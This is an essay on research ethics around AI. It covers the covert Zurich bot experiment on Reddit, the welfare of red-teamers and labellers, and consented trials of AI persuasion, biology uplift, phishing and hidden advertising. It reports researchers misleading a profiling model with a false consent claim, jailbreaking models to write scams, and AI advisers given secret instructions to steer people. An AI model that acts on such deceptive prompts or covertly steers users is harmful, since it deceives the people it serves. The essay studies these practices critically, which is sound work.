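The researchers also misled the model that did the profiling. Their prompt, reprinted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and instructed the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The model might have done the work without this lie, but the lie suggests that the researchers expected the lack of consent to be a problem. They could have run a study with forum members who had agreed to share their posting history.

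### Why the committee's advice did not bind

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data and knowingly broke the forum's rule on AI.

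They could do this because the advice was not binding. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on diseases or on the structure and functioning of the human body, which does not cover an experiment on political arguments. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) lists studies of unaware or deliberately deceived people among those that can harm participants, but it leaves project leaders to seek a review if a funder or publisher demands one or if they want one themselves. The committee gives a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion under its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020). The researchers cited an approval number, so they presumably received at least a conditionally positive opinion.

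Advisory review spares harmless surveys a lot of paperwork, and researchers may be franker with a committee that can't block their work. Funders and journals also give it some force by asking for proof of approval, but journals ask after the experiment is over and may see only a line stating that a committee approved it. Zurich's committee spotted the main problems with the Reddit experiment but could not enforce its recommendations. If it could have required the researchers to obey the forum's rules, they could not have run the study in this form. Cornell's board did have the power to block research, but it decided that the Facebook experiment was outside its remit.

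According to the forum's moderators in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. The researchers had used a group application, which lets a team register several related studies before settling every detail. Under the committee's 2020 rules, researchers "should" apply again if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on its ethics checklist.

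Under that test, a team that has already answered "yes" to deceiving people and to studying them without their knowledge can add more deception without changing either answer. The committee's newer guidance, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still has this gap. It requires a new application only when a "no" becomes a "yes", and it leaves researchers to check this for themselves.

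It is also unclear who was responsible for the experiment while it was running. *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university told Swissinfo the lead researcher started the study only after leaving in September 2024, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it by then. If so, the team was using the university's approval without its supervision. Reddit and the moderators could have stopped the bots, but they did not know about the experiment. Reddit removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, which somewhat weakens the researchers' point that no user ever suspected AI.

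### From disclosure to legal demands

In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators, describing the message as a disclosure step in their approved study. They apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject's importance made the study crucial. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, review how the study got approved, require moderators' permission for such research in future, and try to prevent publication.

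The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter in future. But the committee had no legal power to block publication, and the university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. It's unclear what the warning achieved, and it can't have had much practical effect if it went to the researcher who had already left.

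The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and later issued a fuller apology. Reddit also improved its tools for detecting such accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

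Leaving the study unpublished may discourage others from copying its method, which is why the moderators wanted this. But the abstract had already circulated, so its striking percentages are well known, and outsiders still have no full paper to check them against.

The university promised an internal investigation, and Zurich's data protection commissioner was considering an inquiry into the profiling. Neither these nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have led to a published outcome by late 2026.

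The faculty's current ethics checklist, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), requires researchers to consider whether their plans fit the norms of an online platform, and its notes explain that this often means working with the platform's representatives. But the checklist only recommends a review when an answer raises concerns. The University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings* page still states that the law requires no ethics review for work outside the medical field. The committee may now examine a study like this one more closely, but it still has no evident power to stop it.

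### Would the study have qualified for a waiver?

In their defence, the researchers argued that the topic mattered, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that their checks had kept the comments harmless. The American conditions for waiving consent did not bind them but are useful for testing that defence. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, applied similar conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

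The study had some social value. Many earlier persuasion experiments used paid participants who knew that researchers were watching, unlike a propagandist's targets. The moderators replied that research had already shown how personalised arguments work and how well AI can write them. They were right that the general danger was known, but a test on unsuspecting people could still show how large it is. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious". This seems fair about the comparison with humans but too harsh about the randomised comparison between the bots. Either way, researchers aren't entitled to skip consent to answer a valuable question if they could answer it another way.

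The second argument is therefore the important one. Telling people which replies came from a machine would have spoiled the result, but the researchers could have asked members to join a study in which some replies, over several months, might come from AI. They could also have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused. The Decoder suggests that the researchers knew the moderators would refuse. An expected refusal does not make consent impracticable in the sense that matters for a waiver, because researchers would then have the most freedom to experiment on the people most likely to object.

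The claim of low risk is plausible for many of the comments. People on the forum have asked strangers to argue with them, and some of those strangers probably lie. No one appears to have identified a user who suffered serious harm. But Hurst thought posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. A survivor might have confided in one of these bots, or later discovered that a story they found comforting was false.

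The researchers also maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder found a bot arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers may have meant that the forum exists for provocative arguments, but a disabled reader could not have known that this one came from an experiment.

Debriefing was the easiest condition to meet, and the researchers handled it badly. Hurst would have required them to explain the study to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. The Stanford team with the hidden driver could not reach every cyclist, but the Zurich researchers had the username of everyone whose post they had answered and could have messaged them all. Instead they told the moderators, and the forum learned of the experiment from the moderators' public post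 several weeks later. The university's 2025 guidance is stricter than Hurst's condition, requiring researchers to tell participants immediately after covert data collection and get their written consent to use the data.

### Who can consent for a forum?

Messaging each poster would not have addressed the harm to the forum itself. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A member who never encountered one of the bots may now doubt a sincere account of abuse, and a real survivor may not be believed. Individual consent would not have protected either of them, because neither was a participant.

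The opposite view is that the members' trust was already misplaced, because other bots were probably posting on the forum, and that a warning may have helped them. That is a reason to publicise the danger, but the researchers added to it for four months before telling anyone.

Hurst argues that researchers entering a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as they would ask a school's administration before running a study in its classrooms. Moderators are an imperfect authority, because the forum's almost 4 million users did not elect them and they can't agree to personal risks on another adult's behalf. But they can refuse access to a space they look after, and in this case they were enforcing a rule that anyone joining the forum could read. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed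 to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part.

Giving moderators an absolute veto would go too far, because the moderators of a forum that spreads racist propaganda could block any study of how it recruits people. The university's checklist allows for such cases by letting researchers depart from local rules if they carefully weigh and justify the ethical implications. The Zurich team would have struggled to justify doing so. They chose r/changemyview because its members argue in good faith and record when they change their minds, and those members had done nothing that called for covert investigation.

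### OpenAI's test with posts from the same forum

OpenAI had already used r/changemyview to measure persuasion without posting anything there. It had its models write arguments in response to existing posts, and recruited raters judged how persuasive the arguments were. The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this particular use, although OpenAI has a licensing agreement with Reddit. But nobody tried to change their minds or told them a false life story. The moderators cited this test as proof that the Zurich researchers could have designed a more ethical study.

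The two tests measure somewhat different things. A rater can find an argument persuasive without holding the view it attacks, while the person who wrote the post has a position to defend and perhaps some pride at stake. Raters also read what researchers give them, whereas a reply on the forum competes with dozens of others, and the poster can ignore it or argue back. Only a field test can show whether members and moderators notice the bots, which matters to anyone trying to protect an election.

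An offline test can compare AI and human replies to the same post under the same conditions, which the Zurich study did not do. A delta shows only that the poster found a reply worth rewarding publicly that day, and the researchers had no way to ask whether any change of mind lasted a month.

Volunteers could have answered that question. Researchers have run large persuasion studies on consenting participants. A similar study could have enrolled forum members with strong views and surveyed them again weeks later. These members would have been more alert to AI than usual, so their results would probably understate how well bots persuade people who suspect nothing.

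The only question that needs real secrecy is whether an unsuspecting forum would notice the bots. Researchers could study it with the moderators' permission, using replies without invented experiences or personal profiling, and message everyone involved as soon as the test ended. The moderators of r/changemyview would have refused, so the researchers would have had to find a community that agreed.

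## Harm to people who red-team AI systems

OpenAI's offline persuasion test kept its models' arguments away from Reddit users, but the raters it recruited still had to read them. Ordinary arguments are easy enough to read, but testing whether a company's chatbot will write racist abuse or encourage a suicide is much harder, because someone often has to coax the chatbot into doing it and then judge the result. This work is called red-teaming, after Cold War exercises in which American troops played the Soviet enemy.

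### Who does the work

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), large AI companies have their own red teams, whose members have secure jobs but may find it hard to refuse a request. Companies also consult outside experts. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Some experts get free use of the models or job opportunities instead of money. Crowdworkers do piecework through online platforms, and contracting firms, often overseas, supply more workers. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading models misbehave, and the organisers opened the event to novices and even children.

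Content moderators mostly judge material that someone else has made, while a red-teamer may have to imagine being a trafficker or a terrorist, work out what that person would ask for, and assess whether the answer would help. Some red-teamers play a vulnerable user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports one worker saying that the job involved reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language.

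In 2023 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content, and interviewed 22. Some described guilt or intrusive thoughts, and one could no longer watch certain films and television programmes. On average, though, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who were good at red-teaming could feel worse about themselves, because success meant they had made the model produce something vile. Only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming, too few to show how common these problems are among red-teamers. The nine typically spent 15 hours a week on such material, while most of the full group spent 30 to 40.

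### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

In an early study, Anthropic took more care over its workers than many later projects seem to have done. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held 38,961 short conversations in which they tried to get the company's models to say harmful things.

The instructions warned workers about the kinds of content they might see and explained why Anthropic was collecting it. Workers chose their own topics and could avoid any that upset them. The researchers also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk and alternating this work with less harmful tasks.

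Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15, which was California's minimum wage. But the researchers' advisers had recommended paying for time, because quotas add stress. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of about 620 conversations each.

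Ganguli and colleagues reported that red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. That conclusion rests partly on informal feedback. The formal well-being survey covered a different job, reviewing transcripts of the attacks, and drew 49 responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive.

Those reviewers also had the best conditions. They earned at least $20 an hour, could preview and skip transcripts, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Anthropic gave them this extra support because it considered reviewing potentially riskier than attacking, though later research on red-teaming suggests that attacking may carry a risk of its own. The survey asked reviewers how the task they had just finished made them feel, so it would have missed distress that appeared later.

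### Acting out the harmful user

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teamers face a distinct hazard because they help create the disturbing material. They are particularly concerned about moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deeply held beliefs. Other reported effects include poor sleep, constant alertness to danger and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

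Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming a chatbot can harm people even if they know it cannot be hurt. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a simulated learner, although they knew she wasn't real. Their stress was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The paper also cites studies of soldiers who had killed and of slaughterhouse workers, which are much less relevant because the victims were real.

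The paper compares red-teaming with four other occupations and borrows safeguards from each:

| Occupation | What it shares with red-teaming | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing harmful characters | Routines for stepping out of the role, such as separate accounts for work; group discussion afterwards |
| Mental health professionals | Facing an endless supply of possible harm | Varied projects; seeing the work as part of a larger effort |
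| War photographers | Recording disturbing scenes | Personal exposure limits; staff who recognise signs of distress |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material again and again | Paid peer supporters; confidential counselling; news of what the work achieved |

Pendse and colleagues did not test these ideas on red-teamers. The comparisons make the risk plausible and suggest sensible precautions, but they can't show how many red-teamers are harmed or whether an actor's routine would help them.

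More direct evidence comes from South Korea, where graduates of universities outside Seoul are stereotyped as less able. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes provoking chatbots into expressing that stereotype. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after.

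Participants' distress rose sharply (d = 1.08). If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of them would have finished more distressed than they started. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because their reactions were worrying.

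Even so, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise could be due to the task being tiring, and the questionnaires measured only the immediate effect. No participant later reported lasting distress. The study shows that a single session can upset people when the abuse is about them, but it provides little evidence about the effects of doing this work for a year.

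### OpenAI's data workers in Kenya

Data labellers don't have to invent abuse, but they may read a great deal of it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose Kenyan employees labelled them as sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers. The companies disputed parts of the account:

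| Issue | Workers and documents | Companies' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Workload | 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift | Sama: 70 passages. OpenAI: it set no productivity targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers repeatedly refused individual sessions | Sama: individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |
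| Right to refuse | Not reported | OpenAI: it understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that exposure had a limit |

All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a passage about a child witnessing a sexual act. By the workers' figures, they had to read and classify a passage every two to four minutes, and some passages were over 1,000 words long. That pace would leave little time for counselling, even if Sama offered as much as it said it did.

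OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, a rate that Sama said also covered its other costs. OpenAI left pay and mental health care to Sama, and in its reply OpenAI described what it understood Sama to be providing. A company that commissions such work could require proof that the protections exist.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project, and OpenAI attributed the request to a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to other jobs at Sama and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, while others lost their jobs. The bonus added around 40% to a junior labeller's basic salary, so opting out of explicit material would probably have been expensive even without a formal penalty.

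### The lawsuits against Scale AI

American contractors have since made similar complaints. In a class action filed on 17 January 2025, workers accused Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, and two related firms of negligence and unsafe working conditions. They say the companies did not accurately disclose how disturbing the content would be (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). The six plaintiffs allege they had to write prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate psychological support, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*.

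The previous month, another contractor had accused Scale AI of wrongly classifying its workers as independent contractors and underpaying them. That complaint also alleged that workers had too little time to draft safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence (Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024)).

The complaint about disclosure fits other research. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers often get little or no warning of graphic content, and that research on protecting workers from it has focused on full-time moderators. Giving a warning takes almost no effort, and Anthropic was already doing so in 2022.

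### Which safeguards work?

Most of the proposed safeguards come from content moderation or other jobs, and the evidence for them is thin:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Screening | Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, but had no unscreened group to compare |
| Rotation between projects | Advice borrowed from social work |
| Limits on exposure | Content workers with longer weekly exposure slept worse, but distress rose even in a 45-minute session |
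| Blurred images | Researchers have studied this mainly for moderating images and video; workers with long stretches of exposure found it more useful |
| Peer support | Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed |
| Paid counselling | Moderators were less distressed where it was available, but those who used it were not significantly better off |
| Automation | It reduces how much people must read, but may leave them the worst material |

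The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek therapy, so the counselling result doesn't prove that therapy fails. It does show why offering a service is not enough. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Outside the survey, an interviewee said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Nobody used the on-call therapists at DEF CON, and organisers later took this as a sign that the event was safe. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may need help without asking for it.

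People who have been badly hurt by a stereotype may be the best at recognising it in a chatbot's answer, and also the most likely to be excluded by screening for trauma. Excluding them from a short study seems right, but a company that excluded them from all its red-teaming could miss the harms they would notice.

Blurring does little for a red-teamer who works in text and has to write the abusive request. Automation looks more promising because a model can both write prompts and grade answers. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that running prompts from a prepared list was reassuring because someone else had come up with them. But according to *Locating Risk* (2025), people increasingly get the sensitive cases as software takes over routine labelling. A company that automates most of its red-teaming should therefore expect the remaining work to be harder and have people spend fewer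 hours on it.

Companies could fairly easily test what works by randomly assigning red-teamers to shorter or longer sessions, or to different kinds of support, and measuring their distress and sleep over several months. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for TikTok's holdout group. Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in 2022, enough for two groups of that size.

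### Workers or research subjects?

Such a trial would make red-teamers research subjects, like the volunteers in trials of AI deception. Red-teamers usually count as workers, like safety operators in test cars, but the distinction can be unclear. Ganguli and colleagues call the same people crowdworkers, red team members and research participants, and also surveyed some of them.

The main advantage of being an employee is access to compensation after an injury. American employees can generally claim it without proving that their employer was at fault, although states differ on whether they cover purely psychological harm. Independent contractors are usually not covered and have to sue, so the classification dispute at Scale AI matters for mental health as well as pay. Employees can also organise. Facebook moderators in Kenya voted to unionise after Perrigo's earlier reporting on them, according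 to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

Research subjects get better protection before and during the work. Kim and colleagues had ethics board approval, disclosed the risk in their recruitment notice, and asked participants to confirm their consent at the start. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Anyone who stopped early would still receive the full $38, and one participant did stop ten minutes early. But the Common Rule does not require researchers to compensate injured subjects. In studies above minimal risk, researchers only have to tell subjects whether compensation or treatment is available.

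Contractors and crowdworkers who red-team AI systems can end up with neither an employee's protections nor a research subject's. Companies could give them both by treating them as employees and letting them stop without losing money. An employer could fairly object to letting everyone refuse everything, since somebody has to test whether a model will help a child abuser, and police officers can't decline every upsetting case either. But the company can still ask who is willing to take the worst topics and move anyone who has had enough to other work at the same pay.

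### Confidentiality agreements

Red-teamers often sign agreements that forbid them to reveal what they find. Companies have good reason for this, since a published flaw could help criminals before engineers fix it. But a worker who isn't sure what the agreement covers may say nothing about the work to a partner, a doctor or a therapist. Contractors have even more reason to be careful because they can lose work easily.

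Secrecy also makes it difficult for red-teamers at different companies to compare conditions or campaign for better ones. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover emotional experiences, and propose support groups across companies and a professional association like the ones actors have. But workers shouldn't have to rely on their own reading of a contract. The agreement could explicitly allow them to tell health professionals, family and fellow red-teamers how the job affects them and what the content is like in general terms, while still barring them from sharing the prompts that worked.

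In-house counselling doesn't fully solve this problem. Some moderators avoided it because they feared counsellors would report them to their employer, and others worried about traumatising the counsellor. The company could address both concerns by paying for an outside therapist who has experience with this work and reports nothing back.

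## Volunteers in trials of AI deception and dangerous assistance

Red-teamers can find out what a model will write, but the harm often depends on how someone else responds. A scam email does damage only if a person believes it, and dangerous instructions matter only if a person can follow them. Researchers could use a second model to simulate the victim, but the results would mostly reflect that model's predictions of how people behave.

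Written tests of a model's knowledge can also mislead, because they don't measure how much the model helps a person. By 2025 leading models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks, which raised fears that they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put beginners in a laboratory and found that access to AI made no significant difference to how many completed the main tasks. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

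### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform with and without AI help. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally help block dangerous answers.

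Participants could see whether they had AI, so the trial did not depend on deception. An ethics board approved the protocol, and everyone gave written consent. Participants could leave without penalty and keep their pay for the hours they had worked, though a bonus for finishing gave them some reason to stay.

Supervision was harder to arrange because the researchers wanted to know what a novice could do alone, and an unguided beginner can get hurt in a laboratory. Staff gave no technical training or help, but participants completed safety training online and in person before starting, and the researchers excluded anyone who refused to follow the rules. The researchers also chose materials that don't cause disease and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that completing all five did not amount to making a dangerous virus.

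Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models were safe, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

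The findings could also have been dangerous, because if AI had proved a large benefit, knowing that would have been useful to a would-be attacker. The Common Rule excludes that risk from a review board's assessment, but Hong and colleagues set up a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. That board assessed the risks of publishing the findings and authorised publication.

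This is a good model for other uplift trials, except that two of the board's ten named members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had publicly registered the trial in advance, so outsiders would have noticed if the results never appeared. But AI companies have an interest in reassuring results, so it would be better to keep their representatives off a board that decides what to publish.

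### Political persuasion on 76,977 people

The UK government's AI Security Institute worked with several universities on a much larger trial of persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Committees at Oxford, MIT and the Institute approved the research. The researchers disclosed in the consent form that participants might talk to an AI model, whereas the Zurich researchers had hidden their use of AI from Reddit users.

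Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement again and were debriefed. An average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The most persuasive versions moved it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

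Those versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate, so a participant could receive six or seven false or misleading claims about British politics. In one part of the trial, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. Compared with an instruction to use facts and evidence, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points and did not make the model significantly more persuasive. An ethics board that considered only the deliberate fabrication would have missed most of the misinformation.

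The researchers chose a politically balanced set of 707 issues, so the trial probably didn't push the participants as a whole towards one party. This balance protects the public more than a participant who now believes something false.

### Scam emails to older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters journalists and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether scam emails written by chatbots would fool older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes recruiting 108 unpaid volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to join a behavioural email study approved by Harvard's ethics board. Each then received up to three messages, such as an offer of free coffee or a discount programme.

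Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining that the link was part of the study. The researchers took no money or bank details. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 as "compromised", which is too strong a word for clicking a link. Because the sample was small, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be from 6% to 18%.

Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters investigation, compares the results with test scams that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent to their employees, 5.8% of which succeeded. This makes the chatbots look more effective than they were, because Proofpoint's figure counts emails rather than people. Only 12 of the 268 emails in the Reuters test (4.5%) succeeded. The test also included no scams written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more convincing.

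Volunteers who clicked got a quick debriefing, but the paper doesn't describe any explanation given to the other 96. Some of them may have believed an offer without clicking, or worried about why scammers had their address. Another email explaining the test to all 108 volunteers would have dealt with this.

### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

Researchers at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, it might suggest a particular calorie-tracking app. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that 179 people each did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots: one with no advertisements, one with hidden advertisements and one with labelled advertisements.

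In the *Ads that Talk Back* study (2024), the consent form gave the goal as examining chatbot personalities and personalisation. This was partly true, since the chatbot personalised its advertisements, but it would not have led most people to expect advertisements. Half of those who received them, labelled or not, said they hadn't noticed any. Many preferred the answers with advertisements, even though the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks.

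At the end, the researchers disclosed the deception to participants who had seen advertisements and let them opt out with full payment of $5. Since these participants had already finished, opting out could only mean withdrawing their data.

### Advice decided by a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people who use AI at work usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption on 50 professional analysts who did not know it was being tested. The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether it should expand or end an advisory programme.

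The analysis involved four decisions, such as which statistical method to use, each with two defensible answers. A coin toss determined which option the AI would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the AI had secret instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other.

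Across the four decisions, the analysts went with the AI's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The AI's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not quite statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the AI's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the AI in any answer. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six people guessed the study was about AI's influence and nobody suspected a coin toss.

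Both options were reasonable, so the analysts might have deferred less if the AI had argued for something clearly wrong. A separate experiment suggests that AI can still mislead many people. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional problems. When advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, the odds that people preferred one rose about five- to eightfold.

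The Anthropic design was less likely to harm its participants. The cooperative was fictional, so choosing the wrong statistical method would hurt nobody, and the AI gave the analysts real arguments. In the other trial, the advisers recommended bad responses, including self-blame, to problems such as low self-esteem. A participant who has such a problem in real life could follow the advice after the trial, so this kind of trial needs careful screening and a debriefing that explains why the advice was bad.

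### Consent that leaves room for deception

The phishing and advertising studies both relied on partial disclosure, in which researchers describe a study in general terms and withhold its purpose. Whether this is fair depends on whether the missing fact would have changed someone's decision to join. Most people willing to try a chatbot for $5 would probably still have done so if they had known it might advertise to them. Fraud is a more sensitive subject. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old volunteer who clicked on a link, had nearly lost $200 to a real scam the previous Christmas, and someone who had lost their savings might have refused to join a study of scams.

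Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to agree in advance to be misled. The volunteers in California could have been told, "Over the next three months, some of the emails we send you will be imitation scams." They would have known what kind of trick to expect but not when it would come.

A warning may put people on guard. Heiding and Lermen thought even their vaguer description, followed by several messages in a few days, might have made the volunteers more cautious. But few people stay alert for three months. Employers' test scams offer some support for this, since many employees know their company runs them and a few still click.

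Researchers studying AI advice could tell participants that the assistant may have hidden instructions. This would change what the study measures, because people might check the advice more carefully. Researchers could warn only half of the participants and ask the others to agree in more general terms to being misled. Comparing the groups would show whether a warning helps people resist misleading advice, which is arguably more useful than showing again that people defer to the assistant.

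Letting people withdraw their data after a debriefing, as the Michigan researchers did, gives them control over whether it is used. It doesn't make up for a harmful experience, and it can skew the results just as dropouts can, so researchers should report how many people in each group withdrew their data.

### Does debriefing undo a changed belief?

Ethics boards often accept deception because researchers will correct it afterwards, but few of these trials checked whether the correction worked. In the persuasion trial, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after their conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of its effect on their opinions remained. The original effect was about 10 points, so roughly four points remained despite the debriefing.

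This result shows that a debriefing at the end of a session can't be relied on to return people to their original views. It doesn't prove that the debriefing failed, because everyone received one, and its effect on the decline can't be separated from that of ordinary forgetting. Some of the lasting change may also have been reasonable, since most of the AI's claims were accurate and people are entitled to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

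Older psychology research gives a reason to expect this. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people invented scores on a test of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions can persist, worked much better.

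The Anthropic study suggests that AI could make the problem worse. Someone who now considers an AI's argument their own may not know what to discard when a researcher says the AI was biased. A debriefing would need to go through the particular arguments the person heard.

That used to be impractical in a large study, but software could now do much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check the AI's claims, and its accuracy ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A similar system could list the doubtful claims in each conversation before the participant leaves. It would make some mistakes, so people would have to check the most important corrections.

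Researchers could also measure the effect of debriefing without leaving anyone permanently misinformed. They could debrief a random half of the participants immediately, ask everyone for their opinions again a week later, and then debrief the rest. The delay would be acceptable after an argument about parking charges, but not after false medical advice or shortly before an election.

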